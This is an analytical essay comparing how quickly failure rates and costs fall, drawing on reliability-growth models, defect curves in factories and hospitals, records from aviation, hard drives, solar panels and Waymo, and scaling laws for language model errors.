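Failure rates in industry often fall along experience curves, but only while people keep finding and removing the causes of failures. The most detailed evidence comes from tests of military equipment, where each doubling of test time typically cuts the failure rate by about a fifth. Manufacturing costs fall by about the same proportion with each doubling of output. This similarity is limited evidence that reliability and cost improve at the same pace, because an hour of testing and a unit of output are different kinds of experience, and because published curves come disproportionately from programmes that succeeded.

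### Duane's reliability-growth curve

Reliability growth is the fall in a product's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), J. T. Duane of General Electric reported that several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. He studied five types of equipment, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a British handbook, the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*.

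Duane divided the number of failures so far by the hours of testing so far. On logarithmic scales, this average fell along a nearly straight line as testing went on, which means that

C(t) = K·t^(−α)

Here t is the cumulative test time, C is the average number of failures per hour since testing began, K is a constant, and α sets how steeply the failure rate falls. The equation is the experience curve with the failure rate in place of cost and test hours in place of units.

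The average overstates the current failure rate because it includes early failures from faults that engineers have since fixed. The total number of failures by time t is t·C(t), or K·t^(1−α), and the current failure rate is the slope of that total:

r(t) = (1 − α)·K·t^(−α)

The current rate is therefore (1 − α) times the average, and both fall by the same proportion with each doubling of test time. The table shows a system with α = 0.4 that fails ten times in its first 100 hours.

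| Test hours so far | Failures so far | Average per 1,000 hours | Current rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 16 | 9.5 |

Ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate only 2.5-fold. Cutting it tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability, would take about 316 times as much testing.

Duane's line describes a trend but gives no way to tell real improvement from luck. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the line into a statistical model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the number of failures in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the expected total by time t is λt^β, where β = 1 − α. The failure rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is lower, and rises if β is higher. Engineers can put a confidence interval around β and test how well the model fits. The National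 Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes it as the standard model in US defence procurement, but points out that reliability actually improves in steps, when engineers install fixes, rather than smoothly during testing.

### Where the usual exponents come from

An α between 0.3 and 0.4 means each doubling of test time cuts the failure rate by 19% to 24%. This range fits the historical estimates in the US Department of Defense's reliability growth handbook, *MIL-HDBK-189C*. *The Cost and Benefits of Reliability in Military Equipment* (Alexander, 1988) reports a wider spread that depends on how much effort a programme put into reliability.

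| Equipment or programme | α | Cut in failures per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Duane's five systems | About 0.5 | 29% |
| Equipment measured by time or distance (Department of Defense) | Median 0.32, range 0.23–0.53 | 20%, range 15–31% |
| Missiles and other single-use systems (Department of Defense) | Median 0.47, range 0.27–0.64 | 28%, range 17–36% |
| Low reliability effort (Alexander) | 0.1–0.3 | 7–19% |
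| High reliability effort (Alexander) | 0.5–0.6 | 29–34% |

The median exponent, 0.32, happens to equal that of the aircraft labour curve. Compton and colleagues estimate that manufacturing costs usually fall by 10 to 20% with each doubling of output, so failure rates seem to fall at least as steeply as costs. Taken at face value, these exponents are no reason to expect reliability to improve more slowly than cost.

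The data behind these estimates are thin, however. The handbook gives no source for its historical estimates, and it dismisses Duane's suggestion that 0.5 could serve as a universal value. Alexander reanalyzed the data from four of Duane's five plots, using the failure rate in each interval instead of the running average. The exponent still averaged about 0.5, but individual values changed, sometimes significantly, and the points generally fitted the line less well.

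Running averages produce smooth lines almost automatically because each point includes all the earlier data. In 1968, one analyst said that most such plots fitted so well that "it looks as if the data was rigged".

A system can produce a convincing Duane line even when nobody has improved its design. *Reliability Growth Prediction* (Gates, Gibson and McLain, 1986) gives the example of a system that fails five times in its first 100 hours, as a few bad parts fail, and then once every 100 hours. The failure rate is constant after the first 100 hours, but the running average over 1,000 hours gives an α of 0.43, which would suggest to a reader of the plot that each doubling of test time was cutting the failure rate by 26%.

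Their study for the US Air Force also has some of the best raw data, because it includes failure times for individual pieces of aircraft electronics. They fitted Duane's line to 31 items and found a median α of 0.29. Nine items had a negative α, meaning failures appeared to become more frequent, but most of those nine had few failures or fitted the line poorly. They also fitted Crow's model, and for ten of the 31 items, one method's best estimate shows reliability improving while the other's does not.

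### Test, find the cause, fix

Defence engineers call the process that produces the curve "test, analyse and fix". They run the system until it fails, trace the failure to its cause, change the design or the manufacturing process, and test again to check that the change worked and caused no new faults.

Running a product for longer reveals more of its faults, but the failure rate falls only if someone removes them. If a technician replaces a broken part with an identical one, the system runs again but fails as often as before. One interface unit in Gates and colleagues' data failed 15 times, and the first seven failures all came from the same design defect. Similarly, a language model won't become more reliable just by answering more questions. Its developer has to use the failures to change the model or the software around it.

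Testing has diminishing returns because common faults show up first. A fault that causes a failure every 100 hours will soon appear in testing. One that causes a failure every 10,000 hours takes about 100 times as long to find, and fixing it reduces the failure rate by only a hundredth as much. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* gives this explanation.

Fixes are also imperfect. By the Department of Defense's estimate, the average fix removes about 70% of the failures from the fault it addresses, and engineers leave some faults alone, for example in parts bought from other companies. Once they have found and addressed every fault they intend to fix, the lowest failure rate they can reach is

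initial rate × (1 − share of failures addressed × effectiveness of fixes)

If a test programme addresses 95% of the initial failure rate with fixes that are 70% effective, about a third of that rate remains, so the programme can achieve at most a threefold improvement, however long testing continues. A tenfold improvement would require fixes that are about 95% effective. Duane's curve has no such floor, so extending it far enough will always predict a lower failure rate than the programme can reach.

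For predictions, Gates and colleagues favoured an alternative called the IBM model. It assumes that some failures are random and occur at a constant rate that testing can't reduce, while the rest decline exponentially as engineers find the defects behind them. Under this model, the failure rate can fall rapidly at first and later almost stop falling.

The effort a programme puts into reliability can matter more than the length of its testing. In the British manual's example, a system starts with an average of 60 hours between failures and needs to reach 600. This takes about 1,000 hours of testing with an α of 0.6, which the manual associates with a vigorous programme, and 9,000 hours with an α of 0.4. With an α of 0.1, which represents little attention to reliability, 10,000 hours of testing would raise the average to just over 100 hours. But the studies behind Alexander's ranges never defined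 "high" and "low" effort, so analysts may have been more likely to call a programme vigorous if its failures fell quickly.

The Carousel, a navigation system for the Boeing 747, is an example of this process outside a test laboratory. Its manufacturer had guaranteed 1,500 hours between failures, but early units lasted about 100. According to Alexander, one improvement programme in the late 1960s raised this to 500–600 hours, and a second reached 1,500 a few years later. By the 1980s, civil versions lasted more than 4,000 hours. The designers thought experience on working aircraft was critical, because a fleet produced more information in a short time than years of testing could. Fleet use revealed the faults, but the first two programmes cost three times as much as the original development, before adjusting for inflation.

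### Defects in factories and hospitals

Factories offer a closer parallel to cost curves because they can track defects and costs against the same output. Compton and colleagues' data cover 20 years of light bulb production, nine years of small electric motors and about a decade of iron castings. Defects fell throughout and showed no sign of levelling off, even in the motors, where production defects were already down to a few tens per million. The companies attributed this to constant attention to quality, not to volume alone.

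The paper cautions against comparing the constants in these curves across products, since each factory defines a defect differently. For example, counting scrapped castings measures quality differently from counting faulty bulbs that reach customers.

Arthur Schneiderman, one of the first to apply learning curves to quality, plotted defects against time instead of output. In his exponential version, defects halve over a fixed period, the half-life H:

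D(t) = D₀ × 2^(−t/H)

Expressing quality improvement as a half-life makes it easy to compare with the yearly fall in language model prices. A half-life of one year is a twofold yearly fall, and matching a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price would take a half-life of 3.6 to 5.2 months. Compton and colleagues note that Schneiderman's curve agrees with an exponential curve based on output only if the factory produces at a constant rate, which seldom happens.

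Experience does not automatically improve performance, even in organisations that work at it. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) reviews research on how organisations turn experience into better performance. In one study, Lapré and his colleagues examined 62 quality projects at a tyre-cord factory. Projects that explained a problem and produced a solution that worked on the factory floor sped up the reduction in waste, while those that explained a problem without producing such a solution slowed it down. The company then tried to copy its most successful production line at other plants, but the results were disappointing, partly because it neglected to win over managers there.

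Researchers observed 120 problems that hospital nurses faced at work. In 92% of cases, the nurses dealt with the immediate problem and ignored its possible causes, so it could happen again. They were busy, and some may have been reluctant to take up a doctor's time. By contrast, in a study of 23 newborn intensive care units, death rates were lower where staff had learned both how to carry out new practices and why they worked.

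Organisations also learn at very different rates. Dutton and Thomas collected more than 100 cost curves and found that the change in unit cost when output doubled ranged from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. Sixteen hospitals that adopted the same new form of heart surgery also learned at widely different rates. Researchers compared two of them in detail and found differences in how stable their surgical teams were and whether the teams discussed operations afterwards. An industry's average exponent is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular company will achieve.

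### Hours, units or years

An experience curve's exponent is hard to interpret without knowing how experience is measured, because equal learning rates can give very different results if one kind of experience doubles more often, as with solar panels and space launch. If failure rate and unit cost each fall 20% per doubling, testing a prototype for 1,600 hours instead of 100 cuts its failure rate only 2.4-fold, while raising cumulative output from 100 units to 100,000 cuts the unit cost more than ninefold.

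To convert one exponent into the other, we need to know how operating hours grow with cumulative output. If operating hours grow as N^c, where N is cumulative output, an exponent of α per hour becomes α·c per unit. Suppose a factory makes products at a steady rate and they all stay in use. Doubling cumulative output then quadruples cumulative operating hours, so c is 2. If engineers keep fixing faults at the same exponent of 0.32 per hour, the exponent per unit is 0.64. The failure rate then falls by 36% with each doubling of output, compared with 20% for each doubling of operating hours. But if the company stops fixing faults once production starts, the failure rate doesn't fall at all.

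Even for factories, cumulative output isn't always the best measure of experience. Lapré describes two studies, one of bomber production and one of tyre cord, that compared it with calendar time and the highest rate of output a plant had reached. The highest rate explained improvement best in both, perhaps because expanding production forces people to solve new problems. In the early stages of semiconductor manufacturing, the share of usable chips rose with the amount of engineering work, not with the number of chips made. The equivalent for language models might be the amount of research and testing rather than the number of questions answered.

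Experience can also become less useful when a product changes. The National Research Council notes that a system may fail more often if engineers add new functions, or if they fix its faults at low temperatures and then test it at high ones. The Department of Defense allows engineers to start a new growth curve when conditions change enough to introduce a new set of faults. Replacing a language model can also cause new failures, as when GPT-5.6 failed on business workflows that GPT-5.5 had handled reliably.

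### Programmes missing from the curves

Reliability probably tends to improve more slowly than published curves suggest. Companies tend to start an improvement programme when they expect large gains at a reasonable cost, so Alexander considered his own figures too optimistic for a typical programme. One of his cases, the guidance system of the Minuteman missile, improved from 600 hours between failures to more than 9,000, but it had the highest national priority. Compton and colleagues were surprised by how few companies kept the records needed to draw a quality curve, and those that did may well be the ones that manage quality best.

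Selecting only items whose data fit a line well creates the same bias. In Gates and colleagues' results, 12 of the 31 items had at least five failures and a line that explained more than 75% of the variation. The median α for those 12 was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for all 31. An analyst who kept only those 12 would therefore have confirmed Duane's original figure. Steep lines tend to fit better by this measure because a flat line explains little of the variation, even when the failure rate is constant.

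Less successful programmes are common. The National Research Council found that US defence systems too often had far more failures in early tests than planners expected. In some programmes, reliability stalled well below its target while testers kept finding new faults. Alexander describes a study that tried 30 equations on data from 23 spacecraft programmes and found no significant link between investment in reliability and how long the spacecraft lasted, though the spacecraft were already very reliable.

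The National Research Council accepts using reliability growth curves to plan tests and track progress, but opposes using them for forecasts without thorough validation. It expects that validation would usually show that the curves fail to predict reliability beyond the very near future.

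## In other technologies, did cost or reliability improve faster?

Which improved faster has varied by technology. Since about 1980, the risk of dying on a flight has fallen by roughly 7% a year, while US airfares have fallen by only 1.5% a year. For solar panels and hard drives, prices have mostly fallen faster than failure rates, although the result for hard drives depends on the starting year. Driverless cars are the closest parallel to language models in a dangerous setting. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but their advantage has hardly grown since the first few million miles.

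### Air travel

MIT professor Arnold Barnett measures air safety in deaths per passenger boarding, the chance that someone who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures from his latest paper, written with Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Boardings per death | Fall in risk since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
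| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7-fold |

The last period is shorter than the others, at about seven and a half years, so its 1.7-fold fall works out to 7% a year, the same as the long-run average. The figures so far show no sign of a level of risk that airlines can't get below, though Barnett remarks that people might expect one.

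Fares have fallen much more slowly. According to A4A, the trade association of the large US airlines, a domestic trip cost about 50% less in 2025 than in 1979, after inflation and including fees, a fall of 1.5% a year. The official average fare from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) understates what passengers now pay because it leaves out optional charges such as baggage fees.

Worldwide deaths per airline boarding fell 18-fold between 1978–87 and 2018–22, or 7.5% a year. The comparison with price is imperfect because A4A's figure is for American fares. But even if the price of flying had fallen twice as fast as that figure, safety would still have improved more than twice as fast as price.

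The latest death rates depend on very few crashes. In the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, Europe and China, 153 passengers died in 2018–22, and 123 of them were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the rate would have been about a fifth of what it was. The figures also end before the collision near Washington's Reagan airport in early 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

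The trend also depends on which deaths are included. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, and they report these separately. Their other figures imply roughly 1,000 deaths from accidents and attacks in 2018–22. Adding the Covid deaths would raise the risk to about its 1998–2007 level.

### Hard drives

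Hard drives offer the best-matched data, because one buyer, the cloud storage company Backblaze, has published both what it pays for drives and how often they fail. Its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022) reports that it paid an average of 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009, 3.3 cents in 2017 and 1.44 cents in November 2022. That is a compound fall of about 1.2% a month, or 14% a year. Backblaze gives a figure of 0.52% a month because it divided the total fall of 87% by the number of months.

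Whether failures fell faster than that depends on the starting year. Backblaze calculates an annual failure rate by dividing the number of failed drives by the total running time of all its drives. The rate was 1.37% in 2022, and the table shows the yearly fall to that level from three earlier years.

| Starting year | Failure rate | Yearly fall to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6.39% | 17% |
| 2015 | 2.47% | 8% |
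| 2016 | 1.95% | 6% |

Hard drive failure rates fell faster than prices when measured from 2014, but less than half as fast as prices when measured from 2016. The later start is more representative because the drives in use in 2014 were unusual. After floods in Thailand caused a shortage in 2011, Backblaze had bought consumer drives and taken them out of their cases. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* acknowledges that this handling gave the drives more chances of damage. Failure rates have not clearly improved since 2022. Backblaze reports a rate of 1.55% in 2024 and 1.36% in 2025.

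Drives seem to last longer now. In Backblaze's 2013 analysis of failure rates by drive age, the rate peaked at 13.7% a little after three years. In its 2021 analysis the peak was 14.2% at almost eight years, and in 2025 it was 4.3% at just over ten. But the company now retires many drives while they still work, so some that would have failed later are never counted as failures. It has also moved from consumer drives to models built for data centres.

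The comparison changes again if failures, like prices, are measured per terabyte. Backblaze's figures imply that its average drive held about 4.4 terabytes at the end of 2016 and roughly 15 in 2025. For every 1,000 terabytes stored, about 4.5 drives failed in 2016 and 0.9 in 2025. Failures per terabyte therefore fell by about 16% a year, slightly faster than the price.

Both ways of counting are valid. An operator storing a fixed amount of data now has far fewer broken drives to replace. But each failure affects more data, so the chance that a particular file is on a drive that fails this year has fallen only as much as the failure rate per drive. For a customer storing that file, price has improved faster than reliability.

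### Solar panels

Solar panels got about 12% cheaper each year between 1975 and 2023, according to Terzi and Nicoli's figures. They have also become more durable, but there is less evidence of how quickly.

Solar panels can fail outright or gradually produce less electricity. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) found a median of 5 failures a year per 10,000 panels in systems from 2000–2015, and twice that in systems from 1980–2000. The earlier systems had more failures even when compared with later ones of similar age, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. The failure rate fell by about 4% a year between the midpoints of the two periods.

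Less is known about the trend in gradual losses. *Photovoltaic Degradation Rates* collected almost 2,000 measurements from 40 years of field tests and found a median loss of 0.5% of output a year. Whole solar plants lose output faster, because inverters, wiring and other equipment also deteriorate. In 2022, pv magazine reported an analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which American plants lost an average of 1.2% a year. Large plants built after 2014 lost 0.7%, but their size may account for some of the difference.

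These periods don't line up well with the price data. Panel prices stalled for several years in the mid-2000s, when purified silicon was scarce, so the gap between improvements in price and in failure rates was probably narrower in the years NREL studied than the long-run averages suggest. Over the whole half-century, though, cost clearly improved faster than durability. Prices fell about 500-fold, and none of these measures of durability improved by much more than a factor of two.

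### Putting the records together

The next table shows the factor by which prices and failures fell each year. These technologies changed at very different speeds, so the last column shows how much failures fell, at those rates, in the time it took the price to halve.

| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Yearly fall in failures | Fall in failures per halving of price | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
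| Air travel | 1.015-fold (US fares, 1979–2025) | 1.08-fold (deaths per boarding, 1978–87 to 2018–22) | 35-fold | A4A, MIT News |
| Hard drives | 1.16-fold (per gigabyte, 2009–2022) | 1.06-fold (per drive, 2016–2022) | 1.3-fold | Backblaze, Backblaze |
| Solar panels | 1.14-fold (1975–2023) | 1.04-fold (panels from 1980–2000 and 2000–2015) | 1.2-fold | Terzi and Nicoli, NREL |

Starting the hard drive failures in 2014 would change that row's yearly fall to 1.21-fold and its last figure to 2.4-fold.

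On this measure, language models look more like hard drives and solar panels than like air travel. At the yearly rates given earlier, each time the price of a given benchmark score halved, wrong answers from OpenAI's models on the factual recall test fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 at a constant token price.

### Why safety led in aviation

One plausible explanation is that failures do more harm in some technologies than in others. Disk failures are a routine expense for Backblaze, which replaced 1,225 drives in 2016, about five every working day, and called the workload very manageable. An airline crash can kill hundreds of people, expose the airline to lawsuits and lead regulators to ground its aircraft. This would explain why airlines kept reducing a risk that was already as low as 1 in 350,000 per boarding in the 1970s, while storage companies tolerate a failure rate above 1%.

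Aviation also learns from failures that other industries would ignore. Barnett's paper mainly measures the trend, but he suggests that it reflects technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and accident investigations by bodies like the US National Transportation Safety Board. Backblaze had less reason to find the cause when one of its older drive models reached a failure rate of 10.3% in late 2025. Its staff ruled out temperature and suspected vibration, but the drives were about seven and a half years old, so the company sensibly scheduled them for replacement, which didn't help anyone build a better drive.

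Differences between countries suggest that better aircraft only partly explain why flying has become safer. In 2018–22, deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, even though airlines around the world buy most of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Training, maintenance and official oversight probably account for much of that gap, and weather, terrain and airport quality may also contribute.

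Another possible explanation, which fits solar power well, is that buyers can see prices but not reliability. AIP Publishing quotes Mark Bolinger, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley, as saying that investors put $6.5 billion into US projects in 2018 based on "as-yet untested assumptions" about the plants' long-term performance. Most manufacturers guarantee that a panel's output won't fall faster than a certain rate, such as 0.5% a year for 25 years, but it takes many years to find out whether that holds.

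More expensive hard drives aren't necessarily more reliable. Budman's *What Can One Billion Hours of Spinning Hard Drives Tell Us* compared Backblaze's consumer drives with its more expensive "enterprise" drives. The enterprise drives failed at a rate of 4.6% a year and the consumer drives at 4.1%. Only 17 enterprise drives failed, so the difference could easily be chance, but the comparison gives buyers no reason to pay extra for reliability.

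However, passengers can't observe an airline's safety either. At one death per 13.7 million boardings, even a very frequent flyer learns nothing about the risk from experience. Poor visibility alone therefore isn't enough to hold reliability back. In aviation, regulators and investigators monitor safety on passengers' behalf.

Solar panels and disks may also have been durable enough already. A panel that loses 0.5% of its output each year averages about 94% of its original output over 25 years. Eliminating the loss would increase lifetime output by only about 6%, and a buyer could get the same benefit per dollar by waiting six months for prices to fall. For whole plants, which lose 1.2% a year, the wait would be little more than a year.

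The same logic applies to disks. When the price of storage falls 14% a year, it halves in less than five years, so operators often replace working drives with bigger ones. *The Bathtub Curve* (2025), a blog post about the economics of long-term storage, argues that owners should want to replace drives "because they are no longer economic" rather than because they have become unreliable. A company that planned to replace its drives after seven years would gain little from drives that lasted 20.

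This explanation fits all three cases better than visibility does, provided that "durable enough" takes into account how much harm failures cause as well as how often they happen. A 1% failure rate is acceptable for a disk when the owner has other copies of the data, but would be intolerable for an aircraft.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison because, like language models, they rely on software that learns from data, and their mistakes can injure people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had reported 170.7 million six months earlier, so more than a third of the total came in the first half of the year.

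Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison, by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and others, that covered the first 7.1 million miles.

| Driverless miles so far | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Difference |
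|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | | | 80% fewer |
| 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's injury-crash rate fell only from 20% of the human rate to 18% while its cumulative mileage doubled more than five times, an improvement of about 2% per doubling. If it had improved by 20% per doubling, as is typical of military equipment, it would have fallen to about 6% of the human rate.

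That comparison probably understates Waymo's progress. The first figure is based on a different method of matching human drivers to Waymo's routes. Waymo also did much of its learning before these figures begin. The project started in 2009 and tested cars with safety drivers, but its driverless service opened to the public only in 2020. The crash record therefore begins after the company had judged the software good enough to drive alone.

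Other drivers also limit how far Waymo's crash rate can fall. Front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of its injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 48% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, but 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. If front-to-rear collisions are excluded, it had about 89% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

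The trend in serious-injury crashes looks better, though the numbers are tiny. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death by December 2025, and still about three by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 20 over the additional 100 million miles. But at Waymo's earlier rate, we would expect only one or two more, so having none is weak evidence of improvement. Waymo also needs police reports to classify these crashes, and some of the recent reports may not have arrived.

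Independent research confirms that the cars are safer than people, though by a smaller margin for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

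That is 68% fewer crashes, and the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Kusano and colleagues had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Going from 55% to 68% would be an improvement of about 11% per doubling of mileage, but the two studies used different criteria for which crashes to count.

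Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large relative to people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

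None of this shows that learned software is generally safe on the road. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are so rare that measuring their rate would take far more miles. Results also differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early driverless cars crashed less often in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while those of its rival Cruise crashed more often, though Cruise's record covered only about three quarters of a million miles. Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

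Driverless cars are not in the paired table because there is no matching series for their operating cost. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of public transport planning, estimates that a taxi costs $1.39 a mile for the driver and 82 cents for the vehicle, before overheads and profit. Removing the driver would save roughly 63% of those costs at most, and a company could make that saving only once.

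The actual saving is probably smaller. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors, and the company still has to pay for cleaning, charging and remote support. Empty journeys also add to the cost. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but almost half its miles there were driven without a passenger. At 82 cents a mile, a car that drives half its miles empty costs $1.64 for each mile with a passenger, before those other expenses. Human taxis also drive empty, so this doesn't mean they are cheaper.

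### How much three cases can tell us

Air travel is a clear exception to any general rule that reliability always improves more slowly than cost. Price improved faster than reliability in the other two cases, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of technologies, the 95% confidence interval for the share in which price improves faster would run from 9% to 99%.

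These cases aren't a random sample, either. Long records of both price and failures, like published reliability-growth curves, come mostly from successful technologies. Aviation has excellent accident data partly because governments treat safety as a priority, which is probably also a reason flying became safer. Including technologies that became more expensive as they became safer, as American nuclear plants may have, would add more cases in which reliability improved faster than cost. Farmer and Lafond tested their cost forecasts on 53 technologies, and testing a forecast of whether cost or reliability will improve faster would require a similar collection with data on both.

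The pace of change is another reason for caution. Language model prices fall at least fivefold a year. Disk prices took more than ten years to fall that much, and airfares would take about a century at their past rate. Investigators had decades to study crashes and change how airlines operate, but developers replace language models within months, which leaves less time to learn from any one version's failures. However, a fix to a language model can reach every user much sooner than a new aircraft design could.

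These cases help identify the conditions that affect how quickly reliability improves. Reliability kept pace with falling costs where failures were very damaging and independent bodies investigated them. It fell behind where buyers could cheaply replace whatever broke. Both situations could apply to language models at once, because the same model might draft marketing copy for one customer and check drug doses for another.

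Even an accurate history might not predict whether cost or reliability will improve faster next. Disk failures fell more than threefold between 2014 and 2016, much faster than prices. They then fell more slowly than prices until 2022 and hardly changed over the next three years.

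## Why might errors fall more slowly than cost?

Errors may fall more slowly than cost because a better chip or a smaller model makes every request cheaper, whereas fixing a failure helps only the requests that would have triggered it. Developers tend to fix common failures first, so later fixes help fewer requests. The gap could widen further because adding computing power reduces errors slowly and rare failures are hard to notice. These explanations are weaker for some tasks, and on narrow tasks errors could fall as fast as prices.

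### Small exponents

Suppose a developer keeps its spending constant, so that cheaper computing buys more of it, and that the error rate follows a power law:

error rate = K·C^(−a)

Here C is effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), K is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly errors fall.

| Exponent a | Cut in errors from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve errors | Compute needed for another nine |
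|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times | 10^20 times |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 90% | 2 times | 10 times |

With constant spending, errors fall as fast as the cost of computing only if the exponent a is at least 1. If a is lower, errors fall more slowly and the hypothesis is true.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that language models can't reach the reliability science requires because their scaling exponents are too low. They start from scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to the resources used in training. The exponents were 0.075 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.05 for compute. Even with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the loss tenfold would take ten billion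 times the resources. Simulations based on random sampling have an exponent of 0.5, which scientists already find hard to tolerate.

Errors might fall more slowly than cost for two reasons. Neural networks can turn inputs with few extreme values into outputs with many, which take far more data to estimate accurately. Larger data sets also contain more coincidental correlations, which a model can learn as if they were real patterns.

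The weak point of this argument is the step from loss to errors. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is an imperfect measure of a model's quality. After the words "my favourite colour is", no model can reliably predict which colour comes next. That uncertainty adds to the loss, even though "green" would not be an error.

Critics pointed out that the exponents rise to about 1/3 once this irreducible part is subtracted. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the irreducible part dominates as models grow. If it makes up 1% of the initial loss, it exceeds the rest after roughly a millionfold increase in resources, and the total hardly falls after that. The mathematics is right, but total loss is the wrong measure of reliability because the irreducible part includes uncertainty that doesn't harm users. The reducible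 part keeps falling. If model size and data each have an exponent of 1/3 and grow together, the exponent for compute is about 1/6, so cutting the reducible part tenfold takes a million times the compute, which is still a lot but far less than 10^20 times.

Success on tasks can also rise much faster than loss falls. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that their scores on twelve benchmarks fitted

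−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the success rate, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. This produces an S-shaped curve. With an α of 0.3, for example, a model that starts at 5% success reaches 91% after a 100,000-fold increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, loss would fall by only 44% over the same range.

When errors are rare, −log Q is almost equal to the error rate, so α plays the same role as a. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted separate exponents for model size (0.34 to 0.82) and data (0.16 to 0.65). Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so when both grow together, the exponents for compute are half as large. Ten times the compute would then cut errors by 53 to 61% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and by 36 to 40% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

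All of these exponents are below 1, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't imply that errors will stop falling. However, they cover only pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues note that later training can change the results. The trends at constant prices include later training and imply somewhat higher exponents. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the odds of a wrong answer to a science question roughly halved while the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold, equivalent to an exponent of 0.4. The equivalent exponent is 0.9 for competition mathematics and between 0.3 and 0.5 for OpenAI's wrong answers on the factual recall test.

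Errors may also reach a floor. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a maximum reliability, which depends on how far the available information can reduce uncertainty about the right output. If someone asks an assistant to book "the usual hotel", even a perfect model can only guess unless it can see past bookings. Extra context would remove that part of the floor, but not the part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself. Prices could keep falling after errors reached such a floor. Krajewski and colleagues looked for limits on success rates in their own data, and for seven of the twelve benchmarks, the best estimate of the maximum was 100%.

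### Rare cases

Small exponents could arise simply because many situations are rare. Rank the situations a model might face from most to least common, and suppose that the probability of the kth is

p_k = c·k^(−s)

with s greater than 1. Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. Suppose also that the model handles a situation correctly if it has seen it before and fails otherwise.

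After n examples, the model has probably seen most situations whose probability is above 1/n. The least common of these has rank k*, where c·k*^(−s) = 1/n, so k* grows in proportion to n^(1/s). The chance that the next request involves a rarer situation is the sum of all the remaining probabilities, which is approximately

c·k*^(−(s−1)) ÷ (s − 1)

Since k* grows as n^(1/s), the chance of meeting an unseen situation falls as

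n^(−(s−1)/s)

If s is 2, the exponent is 0.5. If s is 1.1, the exponent is 0.09, and halving the error rate takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

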